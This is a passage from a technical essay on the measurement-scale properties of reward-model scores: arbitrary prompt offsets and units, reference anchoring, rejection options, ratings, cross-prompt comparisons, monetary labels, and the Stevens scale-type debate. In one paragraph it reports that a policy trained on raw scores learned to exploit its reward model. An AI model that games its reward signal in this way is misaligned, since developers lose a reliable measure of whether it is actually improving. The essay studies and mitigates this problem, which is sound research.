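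Training doesn't require the four levels to be evenly spaced, but the final score treats them as if they were, because it is the average of the labels weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 for one response and 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for another. Their scores are 3.0 and 3.1. If satisfaction counted as 5 instead of 4, the scores would be 3.5 and 3.2, and the order would reverse. These labels determine the offsets but not the spacing, as in Roberts's example of the two groups of ratings.

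To test whether one threshold could separate good responses from bad ones on any query, the researchers collected 948 responses from conversations the model had not trained on, each with a positive or negative reaction. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

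In the four-score table, if the better response to each prompt got a positive reaction and the other a negative one, the AUC would be 1, because 3.0 and 1.5 both exceed 1.0 and 0.5. Adding 3 to the scores for prompt 2 changes them to 3.5 and 4.5. The negative response at 3.5 then scores higher than the positive one at 3.0, and the AUC falls to 0.75. Prompt offsets can therefore change the AUC, but applying the same increasing function to all the scores doesn't.

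*WildReward* reports a clearly higher AUC for its own model than for conventional reward models trained on comparisons. But the test favored its model, because the training and test data came from the same collection of conversations and were labeled by the same procedure, simplified for the test. Two of the researchers checked the test labels and removed complaints that reflected only personal taste. A model could also raise its AUC by learning which queries tend to draw complaints, whatever the response. AUC doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one dataset would work on another, because it summarizes all possible thresholds on a single dataset.

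*Poolwise* includes the larger version of the model in its HelpSteer test, which is a more independent check. The model's top 30 percent had an average rating of 3.24, about the same as for the three models trained on comparisons.

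## Data that fix a zero or a unit

To make claims that ordinary comparisons cannot support, a developer has to adopt a convention or collect a different kind of judgment. The table lists the main options. The first three rows and the fifth assume that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, so one point of reward is one unit of log-odds.

| What the developer adds | Changes that remain admissible | A claim about responses that it supports |
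|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of a dataset's mean score | r + c(x), with offsets that average zero over the dataset | none about a single response |
| A reference response for each prompt | none | this response would beat the reference three times in four |
| The option of rejecting every response | none | judges would accept this response more often than not |
| Ratings on a common form | one increasing function for all prompts | these are the best 30 percent of the pool |
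| Comparisons between prompts | r + b | these are the best 30 percent of the pool |
| Amounts of money | ar + c(x), with a positive | A's lead on prompt 1 matters less than B's lead on prompt 2 |

### Zeros set by convention

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted its reward model's scores after training so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, did the same using answers written by its labelers. It explained that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so the developer can choose a convenient zero.

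Subtracting the mean score removes one free constant but leaves the prompt offsets unchanged. The four scores in the running example (3.0 and 1.0 on prompt 1, 0.5 and 1.5 on prompt 2) have a mean of 1.5. Subtracting it gives A's response to prompt 1 a score of 1.5, the highest of the four. If both scores on prompt 2 had an extra offset of 5, the mean would be 4.0 and the same response would score −1.0, below average.

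An average over many prompts can still be informative. If a policy answers the same prompts as the human writers, the offsets cancel and its average score equals its average lead over them. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote some of the demonstration prompts, but all the reinforcement learning prompts came from users, so a positive average on those user prompts would not have shown a lead over the demonstrations.

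Some developers also set the unit this way. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes the common practice of subtracting a batch's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps training stable. When a batch spans several prompts, its standard deviation, and therefore the new unit, depends on the offsets. In the example, A's lead of 2.0 on prompt 1 becomes 1.85 standard deviations, or 0.81 with the extra 5 points on prompt 2.

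*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean as one remedy for the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models, such as their inability to represent ties. Subtracting the same number from every score changes none of the predicted preferences, so it can't help with those limitations. If the running mean follows the policy's rising scores, it also makes the centered scores look flat on training graphs while the policy improves.

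The centering penalty from the ensemble experiments acts on each prompt, but it sets zero at the midpoint between the scores of whichever two responses the developer paired. No judge supplied any of these zeros, and they give no evidence of how responses to different prompts compare.

Some papers assume a common reward scale across prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a prompt as difficult if the starting model's responses to it get low rewards. Its appendix acknowledges that one could change any prompt's mean reward without changing the best policy, so treating low rewards as a sign of difficulty requires rewards on all prompts to share a range. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids this assumption. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to a coding agent's attempts at each task, describes the scores as local to that task, and standardizes them among attempts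 at the same task with the same outcome.

### Reference responses

A named alternative gives the zero a definite meaning. If y_ref is a reference response to prompt x, the anchored score is

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref),

which is the log-odds that a judge prefers y to the reference. The prompt offset cancels. A score of zero means an even chance of winning, and a score of 1.1 means three wins in four.

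Anchoring scores to a reference response requires no new judgments if the reward model can score the reference. It also doesn't let the data support any new claims, since "1.1 points above the reference" was always a claim about a reward gap. Comparing anchored scores across prompts does add an assumption, which is that the reference is equally good for each prompt. A canned refusal, for example, is a good response to a request for help with a burglary but a useless response to a request for a soup recipe. A soup recipe that scores 3 points above the refusal may therefore be mediocre, while a response to the burglary request that scores 3 points above it must be very good.

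References sampled from a language model have a similar problem, because the model answers some prompts better than others. In *Poolwise*, subtracting the average score of these references made pooled selection worse for all six main reward models.

This matters less for training a policy, since each update compares responses to the same prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward with σ(r − r_ref), the modelled probability that the response beats the reference. The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so without a reference the result would depend on the prompt offset, as with the log-sigmoid transformation.

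Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with this reward. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 70.8 percent of the comparisons. A model trained on raw scores won 0.1 percent because it had learned to exploit the reward model, and one trained on standardized scores did no better.

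Much of that improvement seems to come from limiting the reward to a fixed range, with or without a reference. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores seen so far, which uses no reference, reached 67.0 percent. In a more direct test of the zero, S-shaped functions had consistently higher win rates with the reference than without it. One reference per prompt was enough. Fu and colleagues also report that the modelled probabilities matched the observed win rates well until the policy began exploiting the reward model, after which a claim such as "three wins in four" would have been false.

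The classifiers that Sun and colleagues propose as an alternative to Bradley-Terry training have an implicit reference point. They take each response separately and predict whether it won or lost its comparison. Unlike in Bradley-Terry training, adding an offset to a prompt's scores changes the loss, and a score of zero means an even chance against another response drawn in the same way for the same prompt. But every comparison has one winner and one loser, so responses to every prompt win half the time on average, however good they are. The classifier's zero therefore marks the typical response to each prompt and does not indicate which prompts have better responses.

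### Letting judges reject every response

Best-of-N sampling always returns a response, even if all N are bad. If the scores have an arbitrary zero, they can't show whether a response is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the judge's task so that the scores can show this. The judge sees several responses and may choose one or reject them all. Economists call rejecting them all the outside option.

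Their model gives response i a utility u_i and gives rejection a utility C(x), the standard that a response to prompt x must meet. The judge adds random noise to each utility and picks the largest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, and since the difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic, two responses without an outside option would give back the Bradley-Terry formula. With the outside option, the probability of choosing response i is

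P(i) = e^(u_i) / (e^(C(x)) + Σ_j e^(u_j)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(C(x)), and writing R_i for u_i − C(x), gives

P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(R_j)) and P(reject) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(R_j)).

The ratio of these two probabilities is e^(R_i), so

R_i = log(P(i) / P(reject)).

The anchored score is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejection. Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and 0. The model predicts that judges choose the first 58 percent of the time, choose the second 21 percent and reject both 21 percent. Adding 2 to both scores keeps the odds of choosing the first over the second at 2.7 to 1 but lowers the rejection rate to 3.5 percent. Data on rejections therefore determine the offset, which ordinary comparisons cannot.

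A positive score means that a judge who is offered only this response would accept it more often than not, and zero means that it is just acceptable for this prompt. The standard C(x) may be high for a factual question and low for a playful one, so two responses with a score of zero can differ in quality. If the quality of every response to a prompt and the judges' standard both rose by the same amount, no choice would change. Keeping only responses with positive scores is a sensible way to select those that meet their own prompts' standards, but they are not necessarily the best responses in the pool.

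The model also assumes that adding an option does not change the relative odds of the others. Suppose a single response scores zero, so judges reject it half the time. If they see two identical copies, the model predicts that they will reject both only a third of the time, because each copy gets its own random noise. A real judge is unlikely to find a response more acceptable because it appears twice. The fitted zero can therefore depend on how many similar responses the judges saw. Rho and Lee call the assumption tolerable when all the options answer one prompt, and say that responses with correlated quality would need a richer model.

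How developers clean the data affects the zero as well. If judges choose each of two responses 45 percent of the time and reject both 10 percent of the time, a developer might resample the data so that the three outcomes are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula, the bias this adds to every score is

log(0.333 / 0.45) − log(0.333 / 0.10) = −1.5.

A response with a true score of 1.0 would receive a score of −0.5 and look unacceptable. Discarding rejections loses the information altogether. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, and that its developers left those pairs out of the training data.

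In their experiments, Rho and Lee use the anchored score to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates 16 responses, checks whether the best one exceeds a threshold, and generates another 16 only if it doesn't. A threshold of zero is too lenient because the best of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If 95 percent of the responses to a hard prompt score below zero, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of 16 will score above it. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold until that chance falls back to 5 percent, which here puts it at the 99.7th percentile of scores on hard prompts.

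With the raised thresholds, the system accepted 63 unacceptable responses, 70 percent fewer than the 210 accepted with ordinary best-of-32 sampling. But it also rejected 548 acceptable responses, up from 74. A second version, meant only to save time, used a threshold of zero. It cut the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or by more than 22 percent, and made about as many errors as ordinary sampling.

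The experiment covered a narrow setting in which a language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a response counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier found it more positive than negative. The experiment simulated judges by adding Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores, so their choices satisfied the reward model's assumptions by construction. Rejection had a utility of zero on every prompt, so the experiment did not test standards that vary between prompts. The baseline also used the anchored reward model, so the 70 percent measures the benefit of stricter thresholds, not the anchored model's advantage over an ordinary one.

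### Ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also a choice between a response and a standard. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use one model for both these ratings and comparisons. An item with utility θ_i gets a thumbs-up with probability N(β(θ_i − θ_0)), where θ_0 is the standard, β is the rater's precision and N is the cumulative normal curve. In a comparison, the other item's utility replaces θ_0, and the precision may differ.

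Raising every item's utility by the same amount makes thumbs-ups more common but doesn't affect comparisons, so ratings provide information about the general level of quality that comparisons don't. Ratings don't fix the unit, because multiplying all the utilities and the standard by 10 and dividing the precisions by 10 gives the same probabilities. Goldberger and Rudi therefore set the unit by convention.

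Their aim is to choose the best few candidates from a pool with as few ratings as possible. Learning that all the candidates are better than expected doesn't help with that choice. They therefore had to design their selection rule not to favor ratings that only reduce uncertainty about the average. Similarly, a filter that keeps the top 30 percent of a pool requires knowing how prompts differ from each other but not the pool's average, whereas a fixed threshold requires both.

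Ratings with more levels work similarly. If annotators apply one rating form in the same way to every prompt, a "5" on one prompt means the same as a "5" on another. Scores then no longer have a separate offset and unit for each prompt, and are determined up to a single increasing function shared by all prompts. This makes it meaningful to rank a whole pool of responses and to report the share that reach a given level. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, on a seven-point scale, its best policy's summaries got the top rating for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the human-written ones. Renumbering the seven levels would not change either figure.

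Averages also require equally spaced levels, which the form does not guarantee. The average ratings of selected responses in *Poolwise*, the per-prompt averages it used for training, and the scores from WildReward's model of user reactions all depend on this spacing.

The assumption that annotators apply the form the same way everywhere can also fail. Goldberger and Rudi note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, and their model treats such differences as noise. If a strict rater handles all the poetry prompts and a lenient one handles all the programming prompts, the difference between the raters looks like a difference between poems and programs. Annotators may also judge each response by what they expect for that kind of request. The zero of the ratings then depends on the prompt, as it does with an outside option.

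Numbered ratings alone do not make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. When training uses only comparisons, the loss depends on the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's. On a scale of 1 to 9, a model that puts all its probability on 3 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one would have the same loss if it used 8 and 7. A second training stage uses labels of good, normal or bad to push each response's probability into the matching part of the scale, which limits how far a prompt's scores can shift.

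These labels barely changed the model's average score on four benchmarks. It fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points at three model sizes and rose by 0.7 at the largest. These benchmarks can't show whether the labels anchored the scores, because they measure accuracy within a prompt, which stays the same whatever each prompt's offset is. Testing the anchoring would require a task such as pooled selection.

### Comparisons between prompts

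Judges can also compare responses to different prompts. In the diagram of responses and comparisons described earlier, each judgment that joins two separate pieces removes one free constant. Suppose a judge compares A's response to prompt 1, which scores 3.0, with B's response to prompt 2, which scores 1.5. The model predicts that A's response wins 82 percent of the time. Adding 5 to the scores on prompt 2 would change the prediction to 3 percent, so enough of these judgments would rule out that offset. If comparisons connect all the prompts, the only remaining freedom is a single shift applied to all scores, and selecting the top 30 percent of a pool becomes meaningful.

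Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason. Two responses to one prompt from the same language model are often about equally good, which makes them hard to judge. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes comparing them. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected share of correct labels is at least as high for cross-prompt pairs as for same-prompt pairs under two assumptions. The distribution of quality within each prompt must be symmetric, single-peaked and the same shape for every prompt, and accuracy must rise with the quality gap at a diminishing rate.

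In one of their numerical examples, annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as response quality varies within a prompt, the quality gap has twice the variance for pairs from different prompts, and annotators label 72.5 percent of those pairs correctly.

The experiments compared reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs with ones trained on same-prompt pairs, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, six language models, three kinds of reward model and 40,000 labeled pairs in each main run. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and those trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses. Their advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and small when they consisted of the best and the worst. The gaps between responses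 in randomly drawn pairs were about as small as in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets would benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

Picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt does not depend on offsets, so these results reflect how accurately the scores rank responses to the same prompt. They don't show whether the scores became comparable across prompts.

They also don't show whether people can make such judgments, because "golden" reward models did all the labeling. A program can subtract any two of a golden model's scores, but if that model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its offsets are partly arbitrary, and its labels pass them on to the new model. A person asked whether a sonnet is better than a proof first has to decide what the question means. One annotator might judge which response does more of what its user requested, and another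 might judge which is more valuable. An excellent answer to a trivial question wins under the first reading and may lose under the second, so the annotators' instructions would help determine the zeros. Judgments between prompts may also be noisier, in which case the same difference in quality would produce smaller score gaps between prompts than within them.

### Willingness to pay

The methods so far mainly concern the zero, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) address the unit in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that no training algorithm that learns only which response is better can always select the model its developer likes best.

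The proof needs two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree about which response to each prompt is better, so both would produce exactly the same labels. The algorithm must then give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. (Systems A and B in the four-score table are such a pair.)

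The theorem covers data that record only a winner, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that win frequencies, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, do not measure the size of an improvement either. They compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry gaps would be about equal, although the second correction matters far more. They add that real datasets usually contain one judgment per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

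Their remedy is to ask annotators for the largest amount they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns scores whose gaps match these amounts, by minimizing

(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) − amount)².

If a rater would pay $1 to get A's response instead of B's on prompt 1, and $4 to get B's instead of A's on prompt 2, B is ahead by an average of $1.50 per prompt. With the original scores, A was ahead by 0.5 points.

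A second theorem gives the scale type. If a developer's preferences between models are complete, transitive and continuous, and do not reverse when each model is mixed with the same third model, they can be represented by adding up r(x, y) over prompts and responses, weighted by how often the model gives each response. Two reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when one equals a times the other plus b(x), with a > 0, which is the case of offsets with a common rescaling. Money therefore supplies a common unit but leaves every prompt's zero free. A common unit is enough for choosing between models, because an offset adds the same amount to every model's total, but it would not justify a pooled filter, which compares scores across prompts and so depends on their zeros.

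Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. They reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model with DPO on the choices and another with a version of DPO that fits the amounts. On held-out pairs, the second model's reward gaps predicted the stated amounts with 55.92 percent lower squared error than the first model's did. Some advantage is unsurprising because only the second model trained on amounts, but the result shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern.

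Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They observe that the amounts are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution and conclude that the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. That assumption concerns how judgments of one pair vary between annotators, but the amounts come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution also reflects how much the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. The annotator liked the model favored by training on amounts at least as well as the other in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 percent for amounts and 33.3 percent for choices.

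Results from fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters on the annotators' judgments were more mixed.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
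| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was right about as often overall as the other model. It was right more often on the pairs that raters cared about and less often on style, which is the trade-off the method is designed to make. The differences are a few percentage points in most rows, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for them. In a separate simulation, where a reward model supplied the "true" amounts, the method achieved 50 percent more improvement in average reward. This shows that knowing the sizes of gaps helps when they are correct, but the simulation did not test how well people can state them.

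### Is a dollar a common unit?

The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement valued at $5 is exactly five times as large as one valued at $1. This is plausible for small sums but less so for the medical case, where a rater with $200 to spare can't offer more than $200 however bad the advice is. This ceiling compresses the largest gaps, the ones the method is meant to capture.

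The amounts were also hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments to argue that stated and actual payments do not differ greatly. If people overstated every amount by the same factor, the amounts would still share a common unit, because only the scale factor a would change. If they overstated amounts more for serious-sounding topics than for others, the unit would vary between topics.

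Comparing amounts between annotators is harder, because a rich annotator may offer ten times as much as a poor one for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, and justify this with the theorem that the reward can be multiplied by any positive constant. But the theorem only covers multiplying the whole reward function by a single constant, and their procedure uses a different constant for each of five annotators.

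Suppose one annotator sees only spelling errors and offers $1, $2 and $3, while another sees only medical errors and offers $10, $20 and $30. Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, $1 for the first and $10 for the second, turns both sets into 1, 2 and 3 and removes the difference between spelling and medicine. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would largely prevent this, since everyone would see a similar mixture. Having several people price the same improvements would make it possible to check for the problem, but each pair in the training data has an amount from only one annotator. In a small separate set with overlapping labels, agreement was about 67 percent.

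The test with 401 cases supports the claim that one person's amounts are comparable across prompts. It does not settle whether amounts from different people belong on one scale, because the annotator who stated the amounts also chose between the models. This is again the problem of comparing utilities between persons, and dividing by the standard deviation answers it by convention.

Besides asking for dollar amounts, Whitfill and Slocum tried giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking annotators how many times as valuable each other improvement was. They included both kinds of answer in the dataset. A reference improvement fixes the unit, just as a reference response fixes the zero, and it avoids the question of what a dollar is worth to each person. But the answers are still comparable between people only if the reference improvement matters equally to all of them.

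They also suggest using choices between lotteries. If a rater is indifferent between a certain fix for the spelling error and a 1 percent chance of a fix for the medical error, fixing the medical error is worth 100 times as much as fixing the spelling error. Such choices would give the ratio of two gaps on different prompts without any assumption about money. This method requires people to treat small probabilities consistently, but the theorem's condition about mixing models already requires that.

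## Whether scale types should decide which statistics are allowed

Stevens listed the "permissible statistics" for each of his scale types. For nominal data he allowed counts and the mode. He added the median and percentiles for ordinal scales; the mean, the standard deviation and the ordinary correlation coefficient for interval scales; and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for ratio scales. Textbook authors turned the list into charts for choosing the right test.

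Such a chart gives bad advice about reward scores. Classing the scores as interval data would allow a developer to compare standard deviations across prompts, although prompt offsets can reverse that comparison. Classing them as ordinal would rule out every mean, including the difference between two systems' mean scores on the same prompts, which we can read as average log-odds under the logistic formula. Even Stevens, who called taking means of ordinal data improper, wrote that in many cases it led "to fruitful results".

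Others rejected the rules outright. *Mathematization, Not Measurement* (Thomas, 2019) collects some of their objections. The psychologist Gaito called the scale requirement a "figment of the imagination" of colleagues who had confused measurement theory with statistics. Norman warned that banning the usual tests for rating data could mean discarding about three quarters of research on education, health status and quality of life.

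### Football numbers

The most famous objection is a two-page parable. In Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a retired professor sells two-digit shirt numbers from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor suspects that somebody has tampered with the machine. A statistician calculates that the numbers originally put into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. The difference, in standard errors, is

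(54.3 − 50.3) / (16.0 / √1600) = 10.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the probability of a difference this large in a random sample below 1 in 100. The professor objects that you can't multiply football numbers. The statistician answers that the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for.

The same test works on reward scores. Suppose a developer draws 1,600 responses at random from a large archive of scored responses and scores them again. If the new mean is 0.4 points below the archive's mean and the standard deviation is 1.6, the difference is again 10 standard errors. The developer can conclude that something has changed, perhaps the version of the reward model, without knowing the scale type of the scores.

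Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the test in Lord's story is consistent with Stevens's rule. The story seems to be a counterexample because a test that Stevens forbids for nominal numbers gives a sensible answer, but this assumes that the numbers are nominal for the question the statistician asks. They are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion is about how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and that bias has an interval scale. If we combine two machines by drawing from each in turn, the mean of the draws lies halfway between the two machines' means, and only linear transformations preserve this relation.

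Zand Scholten and Borsboom challenge critics to find a case where such a test supports a sensible conclusion about the nominal property itself. They also report that Lord published a rarely cited follow-up in 1954. In it, he recommends nonparametric methods, such as those based on ranks, for drawing conclusions about an ordinal property that don't depend on the choice of scale.

In the archive example, the mean score likewise measures the state of the scoring system. The responses have not changed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they have become worse.

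### Calculating and interpreting

Statistical tests make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, but rarely about scale types. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, accepts this argument but illustrates Stevens's worry that a result can depend on how ordered levels are coded. Four people rate their satisfaction with life on a four-level form, and the two who own pets choose the two highest levels. With the levels coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t test comparing the means of owners and non-owners gives a p-value of 0.106. With the codes 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, which preserve the order, the p-value is below 0.001. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives a p-value of 0.33 with either coding.

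Williams doesn't conclude that the t test is forbidden. A researcher who always uses the codes 1 to 4 may not care what other codes would give. That is fair if the researcher's claim is about the coded answers, but if the claim is about satisfaction, the researcher needs some reason to think that these codes are better than the alternatives.

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, attributes much of the dispute to confusing the requirements for calculating a statistic with the requirements for interpreting it. Anyone can average any column of numbers, but the invariance test applies to the statements people make using that average.

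Suppose system A leads system B by a mean of 0.5 points over 400 prompts, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 0.15, so the lead is 3.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the true mean difference were zero. This calculation is correct whatever the scale type. But if every prompt has its own unit, another equally good set of scores could have a true mean difference of zero or a lead for B, and a test on those scores would also be correct. The test controls the risk of being misled by the sample of prompts, but it can't establish whether "the mean difference is zero" is a fact about the systems.

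### Does the question determine the scale?

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe a raffle at a statisticians' reception. Guests received tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, which treats the number as a label, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. One author held ticket 56 and concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. Velleman and Wilkinson infer that scale type depends on the question and on whatever else we know, and isn't an attribute of the data.

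A reward score of 3.0 can also be used in several ways. An engineer checking that two servers return the same number uses it as a label. Best-of-N sampling uses its rank among the other scores, and predicting a preference uses the difference between it and the score of another response to the same prompt.

However, the raffle ticket could indicate attendance only because the staff had handed out the tickets consecutively. If they had drawn the tickets from a shuffled box of a thousand, the guest could still have asked how many people were there, but the number 126 would have been almost no help. Similarly, asking which of two prompts has better responses doesn't give their scores a common zero. The comparison requires an anchor or evidence that the offsets happen to be informative.

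Velleman and Wilkinson are more persuasive when they recommend exploring the data first and then checking whether the scale that a conclusion requires is plausible. If a company numbered its shops in the order they opened, a shop's number may predict its sales, but an analyst who treated the number as "nominal", or merely a label, would never find out. Similarly, *Poolwise* found that prompt offsets carried useful information, which a developer who refused on principle to compare scores across prompts could not have discovered.

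They also point out that some statistics don't fit into a single scale type. A trimmed mean discards a share of the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. With no trimming it is the mean, and with almost half the values trimmed from each end it is the median. Stevens lists the mean and the median under different scale types and has no category for the trimmed means between them.

### Scales between ordinal and interval

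Data can also fall between scale types. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey's example of an instrument with small calibration errors that vary along its range. Its readings are not strictly on an interval scale, but treating them only as a ranking would discard most of their information.

Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *On Measurement Scales*, develops the point by considering what researchers believe about a scale's spacing. Someone with an interval scale is certain that the steps are equal. On the standard Bayesian account, the ban on averaging ordinal data makes sense only for someone certain that the steps are so unequal that averages provide no evidence. Few people are certain of either. Even Mohs believed that the steps of his hardness scale, apart from the last, were not very unequal, and later work largely supported him.

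Some comparisons of means hold even on a strictly ordinal scale. If, at every level, one group has at least as large a share of its members at or above that level as a second group, no increasing function can reverse the order of their means. The pet owners meet this condition, so they have the higher mean under any coding that preserves the order of the levels, although the p-value depends on the coding.

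The two groups in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5, 4, 1, don't meet it. Call the four steps between neighboring categories g1, g2, g3 and g4, from the bottom up. The first group's mean minus the second's is

(g1 + g2 + g3 − g4) / 3.

The second group has the higher mean only if the top step is larger than the other three combined. This is true of Roberts's alternative coding, where the top step is 100 and the other three total 97. Now suppose we know that no step is three or more times as large as any other, a bound that Larroulet Philippi uses as an illustration. The top step is then less than three times the smallest of the other three, so it is less than their sum. The first group therefore has the higher mean under every coding that satisfies the bound, even if the steps are unequal.

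Average reward can be treated in the same way. Let L be the sum of A's leads over the prompts where A scores higher, and D the sum of B's leads over the rest. Suppose the true gaps are the measured gaps multiplied by factors that vary from prompt to prompt, with the largest factor at most k times the smallest, m. The worst case for A is that all its leads get the smallest factor and all of B's get the largest. The total is then

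mL − kmD = m(L − kD),

so A stays ahead whenever L/D is greater than k. In the four-score table, L/D is 2.0/1.0, so A's higher average is safe as long as the units differ by less than a factor of 2. The tripling that put B ahead in the section on averages exceeds that limit. If A led by an average of 1.2 points on 60 prompts and trailed by an average of 0.8 on 40, L/D would be 72/32, or 2.25.

Whether such a margin is enough depends on what the scores represent. If they represent how reliably judges choose, and the only doubt is whether to use the logistic or the normal curve, the conversion factor for gaps of up to 4 points varies by about 1.2, and the margin is enough in both examples. If the scores represent how much an improvement matters, the factor could easily be 100, as with the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. A bound on units also doesn't help with pooled selection,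 which would need a bound on the offsets.

Suppes and Zinnes have a related idea, the approximate interval scale, in which the sets of numbers that fit the observations are nearly linear transformations of each other. Suppose judges can only tell which of two gaps between responses is larger. If the best of three responses leads the middle one by more than the middle one leads the worst, the middle score can lie anywhere in the lower half of the range between the worst and best scores. Each further response adds gaps to compare, which can narrow the possible values of each score. Rankings of gaps like those in ResponseRank could in principle supply these comparisons.

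### The dispute in information retrieval

Researchers who evaluate search engines have had the same argument, using data. They usually score a system on each of many topics and then average the scores. One simple metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that this metric and most other popular ones are not interval scales, so decades of published averages may be unsound. They propose replacing each value of a metric with its position in the ordered list of possible values, which makes the steps between values equal.

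Replacing reciprocal ranks with evenly spaced numbers can change which system leads. Suppose only the first four places count, so the possible values are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. System A puts the first relevant result in first place on one topic and fourth place on another, and system B puts it in second place on both. A leads on mean reciprocal rank, with 0.625 to B's 0.5. If the possible values are instead numbered from 0 to 4, A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B leads.

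Ferrante and colleagues recomputed results for seven metrics on several standard test collections. The ranking of systems by average score changed substantially, and on average 25 percent of the decisions about which systems differed significantly also changed. Some significant differences disappeared and new ones appeared.

Alistair Moffat objected that the new numbers were no better justified. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) quote his main arguments in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. In Moffat's view, a metric is an interval scale if its values match how useful the results are to some identified group of users. Reciprocal rank is then right for users who find a first relevant result in second place half as useful as one at the top. He argues that equalizing the steps distorts values that already match users' experience and is unlikely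 to improve the match for values that don't.

Ferrante and colleagues reply that an interval scale requires equally spaced objects, and that Moffat overlooks meaningfulness, which concerns invariance and not plausibility. They note that "A Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane" is meaningful because it is false in both meters and feet.

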